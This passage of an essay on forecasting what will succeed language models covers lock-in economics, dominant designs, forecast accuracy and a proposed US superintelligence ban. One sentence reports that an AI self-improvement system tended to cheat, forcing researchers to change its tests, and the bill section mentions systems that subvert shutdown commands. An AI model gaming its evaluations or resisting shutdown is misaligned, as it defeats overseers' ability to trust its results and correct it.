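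Some of Alexander's readers cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become a true continual learner through added RL. One reader inferred that a continual learner must learn that way from the start. Another replied that language models already learn in other ways, and that companies don't let them continue after release more for lack of a commercial reason than for lack of the technique. Others thought models were bad at "hyperpolation", or extending a pattern in a new direction instead of to new cases of a familiar kind, though one of them gave the obvious answer that most people are bad at it too. The most general complaint was that believers in AGI seldom compare their forecasts with the many technological predictions that have failed. None of these objections refutes a 25 per cent chance, but Byrnes's argument, if correct, would make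 it harder to reuse existing models in the next paradigm.

### Language models as inventors of their successor

According to Transformer, it is increasingly likely that language models will cross some threshold of general intelligence before another paradigm can catch up. It is also possible that a new paradigm is necessary and that language models will find it.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traces the idea of machines that improve their own learning to his thesis, written when computing cost about 100 million times as much as it does now. Recursive Superintelligence, another new laboratory, recently tested the idea on three narrow tasks: training a small language model, speeding up training, and writing efficient low-level code for processors. Its system proposed changes, ran experiments and kept what worked. It achieved the best known results on all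 three tasks. Its processor code cut running time by 18 per cent across 235 tasks. The system also tended to cheat, and the researchers had to change the tests.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, from October 2026, covers more open-ended research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models have done worse at judging ideas without running them. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, the best model agreed with experts on which of two safety proposals was better 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

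AI systems that do research will probably improve architectures before they invent training paradigms, because architectures are easier to test. They can try thousands of new layers by training models with and without each one and comparing the loss. The benefit of a new training paradigm may not show up in the loss at all. RL for reasoning, for example, made models better at solving problems, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, and a test on small models could have missed the gain. AI systems might invent paradigms sooner if they also become good at guessing which expensive experiments are worth running.

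Progress in mathematics persuaded the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published in November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI development, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a claim about a new training method may take months and a great deal of money to check. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

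If Patel is right, calendar years are a poor unit for Lindy's law. Suppose that what matters is accumulated research effort, and that effort grows by a factor g each year. The chance of a successor within t years becomes

(g^t − 1) / (g^t − g^(−a))

If effort doubles every two years, g is about 1.41. With a = 9, the chance of a successor within three years rises from 25 to 66 per cent, and the median wait falls from nine years to just under two. The doubling time is made up, and if ideas get harder to find at the same rate as effort grows, the two effects cancel and the estimates go back to 25 per cent and nine years. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for whole paradigms.

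The successor to language models might also arrive after AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a Google DeepMind essay, lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, better coordination between agents and recursive self-improvement. In that case, a safety finding about language models could hold for the first AGI but not for the system that AGI helps to design.

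## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody can score the current bets against language models yet, but the six earlier cases have at least partial results. In the table, time to adoption runs from the first publication of the winning idea to its use in leading systems.

| Forecast | Date | Level of detail | Time to adoption of the winning idea | Outcome by December 2026 | What selected the design |
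|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will run on parallel logic machines | 1982 | High: language, hardware and speed | Multi-layer networks trained by backpropagation: about 25 years | Wrong, though the machines met their speed target | Cheap mass-market chips; better results from learning |
| Predicting unlabelled data will produce general abilities | 1999, 2016 | Medium: an objective without an architecture | Text prediction: about 20 years. Transformer: about 1 year | Right about the objective | Plentiful free text |
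| RL will teach language models to reason at length | 2022 to 2024 | Medium: a method, often with the wrong reward | Training on reasoning that reached correct answers: 2.5 years | Right about RL; step rewards and tree search lost | Cheap automatic checking |
| People will want agents more than tools | 2016 | Low: a role without a design | Language model in a loop: about 2 years | Largely right about demand | Customers; the low cost of adding a loop |
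| Leading models will still be "Transformer-like" in 2027 | 2022 | Medium, with the key term undefined | Already dominant in 2022 | Probably right | Quality at scale; mature software and chips |
| Models will pass internal states from token to token by April 2027 | 2025 | High: a mechanism and a month | Looping, which developers used instead: 8 years | No public sign of it | Training cost; possibly a shared norm |
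| World models, learning from experience or symbolic methods will overtake language models | 2025 to 2026 | Varies | No winner yet | Undecided | Nothing yet; investors are funding several |

The two most detailed forecasts, from 1982 and 2025, have done worst so far, partly because a detailed forecast can be wrong in more ways.

The delays range from about one year to about 25. The transformer and the language-model agent did not exist when people made their forecasts in 2016, but the other winning ideas were already in print. A forecaster who read widely would often have come across the winner, along with hundreds of ideas that nobody adopted. The delays don't show how fast a typical idea spreads, because that column includes only ideas that won.

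### How an early lead can beat a better design

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argues that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, an economy can become stuck with one even if another would have served it better. AI designs also improve with adoption to some extent, because every company that trains a transformer adds to the software, tuned settings and experienced engineers that the next company can draw on.

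In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time. Each picks whichever of two designs, A or B, has the higher payoff for them at that moment, and never switches. Half, type R, start out preferring A, and the other half, type S, start out preferring B. The payoffs below are invented, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters each design already has.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
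| Type R | 10 + 2n_A | 7 + 2n_B |
| Type S | 3 + 2n_A | 10 + 2n_B |

When the two designs have the same number of adopters, B is better for the field as a whole. Without the bonus for past adoption, its average return to the two types is 8.5, compared with 6.5 for A.

Suppose several R adopters happen to come early, so that A has five adopters and B has one. The next S gets 3 + 10 = 13 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so it picks A. From then on everyone picks A and its advantage grows with every choice, which is called lock-in. B can also lock in, and it needs a lead of only two, because an R who finds two adopters of B and none of A gets 11 from B and 10 from A.

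Until one of these points, A's lead goes up by one when an R arrives and down by one when an S arrives, with equal probability. If A starts with a lead of x, its chance of reaching +4 before −2 is

P(A wins) = (x + 2) / 6

With no head start, the worse design wins one time in three.

A forecaster who knew every payoff in the table could therefore predict with confidence that a single design would take over, but could give B only a two-thirds chance of being that design. The forecaster would not know the order in which adopters would arrive. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur attributes the result to "small events" outside an observer's knowledge. The forecast improves quickly once adoption begins, since A's chance is already 5/6 when it leads by three. This is one reason Jonathan Frankle had an easier task in 2022, when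 the transformer was far ahead, than anyone trying to pick the dominant architecture in 2016.

Arthur also warns historians against assuming that a winner was superior from the start, since it may have become superior through use. He suggests that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had given them equal attention. That example is open to dispute, because the engineering limits of early steam cars may largely explain why they lost.

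Several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. Each adopter in his model chooses once, whereas AI companies train new models every few months and can switch designs, as MiniMax did twice with attention. Repeated choice weakens lock-in, though a company that switches still can't use some of the tools built for the old design. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns or promotes either design.

### The reactor that came from a submarine

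Arthur's model shows that a head start can decide the outcome. Robin Cowan's 1990 paper, "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in", describes a real example. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

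Cowan traced the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which developed it heavily for submarines. Submarines need compact reactors, but size matters much less for a power station on land. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, engineers had years of experience with light water, and competing designs could not catch up.

In the invented example, a navy that bought two units of A before the market opened would raise A's chance of winning from one third to two thirds. If it bought four, A would be certain to win. AI has benefited from early purchases of this kind, since video game players paid for much of the development of graphics processors before researchers used them to train neural networks.

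The evidence for light water's head start is strong, but Cowan's claim that light water reactors were probably inferior is harder to establish. Nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Comparisons between the transformer and older networks have the same weakness. The reactor market never became quite uniform, because Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades and Canada still relies on heavy water.

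### Dominant designs

Historians of technology have also looked for patterns across industries. Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, followed cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A breakthrough began an "era of ferment" in which firms tried many variants. Where patents were not a significant factor, the firms generally settled on a single design, then improved it in small steps until the next breakthrough.

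In each case, the dominant design was a later version of the original breakthrough. The 2017 transformer had one part that read a sentence and another that wrote the translation. GPT kept only the part that writes, and nearly all chatbots descend from that version. Someone who recognised the transformer's importance in 2017 could still have backed the wrong version.

Anderson and Tushman also found that dominant designs lag behind the technical frontier. RL for reasoning is a rough parallel, because the recipe that spread was simpler than the tree searches and step-by-step graders that attracted more attention. A forecaster who looks only at the most sophisticated work may overlook the design that most companies will adopt.

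Testing these claims on AI requires a definition of "dominant design". Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, report that Anderson and Tushman required a design, or a narrow range of designs, to account for more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years. The transformer meets this definition if we count hybrids. RL with verifiable rewards cannot meet it before September 2028, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Anderson and Tushman concluded that people can identify a dominant design only in retrospect.

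Murmann and Frenken also show that when a design becomes dominant depends on the level of detail considered. In cars, the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, but the V-8 version became dominant only in the 1930s. They suggest treating a product as a hierarchy of parts, some of which affect many of its functions. These core parts are very difficult to change successfully, while less central parts can change quickly.

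Applied to language models, this idea explains some of the differences in the table. A developer can replace three-quarters of a model's attention layers and leave the rest of the system mostly unchanged, but passing internal states between tokens would affect parallel training, the software that serves the model and the monitors that read its reasoning. The token is a core part in this sense, so it will probably outlast any particular kind of attention.

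A design can also lose its dominance without a single successor replacing it. Studies in Murmann and Frenken's review found a dominant design in aircraft only from 1933 to 1942, and in motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased because people used the machines for more purposes. The review also lists Rebecca Henderson's study of the machines that use light to print circuits on chips. Experts repeatedly expected this method to reach its limits, but unexpected improvements in components and related technologies kept it in use. The linear and sparse layers now inside transformers may be keeping transformers in use in a similar way.

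### Best, cheapest or earliest?

Coming first gives a design no reliable advantage. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. It was the standard network for language when the transformer appeared, but it lost that position within about two years. In video recorders, according to studies cited by Murmann and Frenken, Sony reached the market first with Betamax, but JVC won by licensing VHS to many other manufacturers.

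The LSTM lost to the transformer despite its head start, contrary to what a simple theory of lock-in would predict. This probably happened for two reasons. The transformer's advantage grew with size, so it was largest for the companies that spent the most. Switching was also easy, because the same processors and much of the same software could train either network. Lock-in therefore seems more likely when a design relies on something its rivals cannot reuse, such as specialised chips.

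It is hard to test whether competition picks the best design, because companies improve the design they adopt and neglect the others. The most useful evidence is the small-scale comparison of LSTMs and transformers, which suggests that transformers were better, though unequal tuning may explain part of the gap.

Cost at scale fits the cases in the table better than quality or priority does, but the cost that mattered differed from case to case. Data for pretraining was cheap to collect, answers in RL with verifiable rewards were cheap to grade, and agents could be built on models that companies already owned. Looping won over neuralese because looping keeps training parallel. A forecaster who knows that developers will economise still has to work out which cost will limit them, and in 2016 few people would have named the cost of checking an answer.

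Needing less compute isn't enough to get a design adopted, either. MiniMax stopped using its more efficient attention for a time because the resulting model was worse at connecting pieces of information. Logic programs found few users even after they took little compute to run. Developers appear to choose the design that needs the least compute while performing well enough on the tasks they care about, and the performance they require rises with every release.

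Several designs have survived competition where the differences between them are small or where customers want different things. Open models use many mixtures of full, linear, sparse and sliding-window attention, and none has replaced the others. Arthur describes a similar case in cotton spinning, where the ring and the mule shared the market until the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton.

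The invented example shows why small returns allow this. If each new adopter adds 0.4 to a design's payoff instead of 2, A needs a lead of 18 to lock in and B needs a lead of 8. Reaching one of these leads takes 8 × 18 = 144 adopters on average, compared with 2 × 4 = 8 when each adopter adds 2. A field with a few dozen serious developers might not reach either lead before the technology changes. Arthur notes that if the benefits of adoption run out, the two designs can share the market indefinitely.

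World models may survive beside language models for the same reason the mule survived. A robot maker and a law firm want different things from an AI system, so a design can be profitable in one market without overtaking the leader in the other.

### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

People outside AI have checked old technology forecasts more systematically. The best-known collection comes from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the forecasts. Fewer than half were correct and on time, but among those about computers and communication the figure was about 80 per cent. A later review from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, considered Albright's method reasonable.

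Fewer than half is a poor result for events described as very likely. According to the futurist Andy Hines, it also rests on the opinions of only eight reviewers. Such scores vary greatly depending on who does the scoring. Hines reports that he and his colleagues rated their own forecasts about 67 per cent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent. In a separate review of futurists, Dan Luu gave Kurzweil 7 per cent. Kurzweil's two scores may not cover the same predictions, but a gap that wide must partly reflect different ideas of what counts as correct.

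*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Quantitative methods were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts were better at judging whether it would happen. Forecasts that got the date wrong were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, and nothing in the data explained why.

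New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 study by the Tauri Group for the US Defense Department. The study also found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate about timing than those based on opinion, and it warned against forecasts without testable dates, measurements or events. By that standard, the forecast in *AI 2027* is unusually good even though it is unlikely to come true, and Branwen's largely correct forecast about agents is weak.

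Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted what technology would do, so Albright's 80 per cent figure gives little reason for confidence in forecasts of AI designs. They predicted pocket telephones, for example, and were right regardless of how engineers built the network. If a forecaster has an 80 per cent chance of being right that some ability will appear, and then has to choose among three equally plausible designs for it, the chance of being right about both is 0.8 / 3, or about 27 per cent.

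The finding about methods has a similar limit. AI has excellent quantitative trends, such as scaling laws and METR's time horizons, and this kind of evidence does well at forecasting timing. But a performance trend can continue through changes of design, such as those from LSTMs to transformers to reasoning models, without indicating that they are coming. Forecasts of design therefore depend mainly on expert opinion, and the polls of 2009 to 2013 and the 2022 survey of language researchers show how unreliable that can be.

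### Norms and law

Developers choose designs for reasons beyond cost and quality. Murmann and Frenken sort the explanations for dominant designs into five groups: the best technical compromise, economies of scale, the benefits of using what others use, strategic moves by firms, and social and political processes. They put the reactors Cowan studied in the last group, along with electricity networks and flight simulators. They report that some scholars think standards for complex and expensive products are more likely to come from negotiation among interested parties than from market competition.

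A shared norm among AI developers would be a political process of this kind. The clearest candidate is the expectation that models should reason in a form people can read, which OpenAI's researchers gave as one reason for limiting the loops in Astra. How much such a norm can achieve may depend on when developers adopt it.

Suppose that a norm takes 4 points off the payoff from design A, through public criticism or the loss of staff who disapprove. If the norm exists from the start, even an R gets only 6 from A and 7 from B, so nobody adopts A. But if it appears after A has seven adopters and B has one, an S gets 3 + 14 − 4 = 13 from A and 12 from B, so even an S still adopts A despite the penalty. Arthur similarly argues that small government subsidies cannot revive a design after lock-in, while large ones may drive out its rival.

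The experts who worried more about Astra's precedent than about Astra itself made a version of this argument. The argument depends on hidden reasoning becoming more attractive as more companies use it, which is plausible but has not been measured. If that effect is small, developers could easily abandon such a design later.

A law can impose a much larger penalty than a norm. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that it was unclear how much support the bill had.

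The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines two kinds of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both kinds and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who evaded the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

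The bill would also outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to a statement from Sanders's office quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

All of these tests concern what a system can do. The summary sets no limit on recurrence and does not require readable reasoning, so a transformer and a world model with the same abilities would get the same treatment. The bill could still influence designs indirectly, because developers would have a reason to prefer systems whose dangerous abilities they can find and remove. They would also have a reason to avoid systems that keep learning after release, since those might acquire a banned trait while customers are using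 them. The wording on easy modification could also matter for agents, because it is very easy to turn a model into an agent by adding a loop.

A pause might instead reduce the variety of designs. Companies would presumably keep using and tuning their existing models, which would strengthen those designs, while the expensive experiments needed to prove a rival design at full scale would stop. But small-scale research could continue, and a long enough pause would give rival designs time to catch up.

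An American law would also apply mainly to American companies, but developers in China make the best open models. The summary therefore calls for international agreements and export controls. If countries adopted different rules, developers would probably build several designs, as happened with nuclear reactors when the British, Canadian and American governments backed different kinds.

### Seven cases chosen afterwards

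Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If a forecaster got four out of seven right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent. That range includes Albright's figures for both all technology and computers, so the AI record could be worse or better than average. Three of the seven cases are also unresolved, although one of them, the wager over the transformer, ends within weeks.

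Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent. Pretraining, RL for reasoning, agents, the wager over the transformer and the forecast of neuralese all concern the same family of models, developed by a few companies. If large transformers trained on text had failed in 2020, all five rows would look different. Some people also appear more than once, such as LeCun, who is in the table for his forecast about unlabelled data and his bet on world models. The seven cases might count as only two or three independent ones.

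Hindsight also affected which cases were selected. A case is easy to study if somebody made a clear forecast and the result became important, so forecasts about forgotten designs are left out. The last column of the table is the most vulnerable to hindsight, since almost any winner turns out to have saved effort or resources in some way once people look for it. Someone who had predicted that logic machines would win could have argued that writing a rule takes less work than collecting thousands of examples.

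The explanation from cost would be more convincing if it passed a test set in advance, and two undecided cases make such a test possible. World models still lack cheap video, and learning from experience still lacks suitable training environments. If cost at scale decides the outcome, neither approach should overtake language models in general use until the video or environments it needs become cheap. If a company took the lead with world models while still paying people to film themselves doing laundry, that would be good evidence against the explanation.
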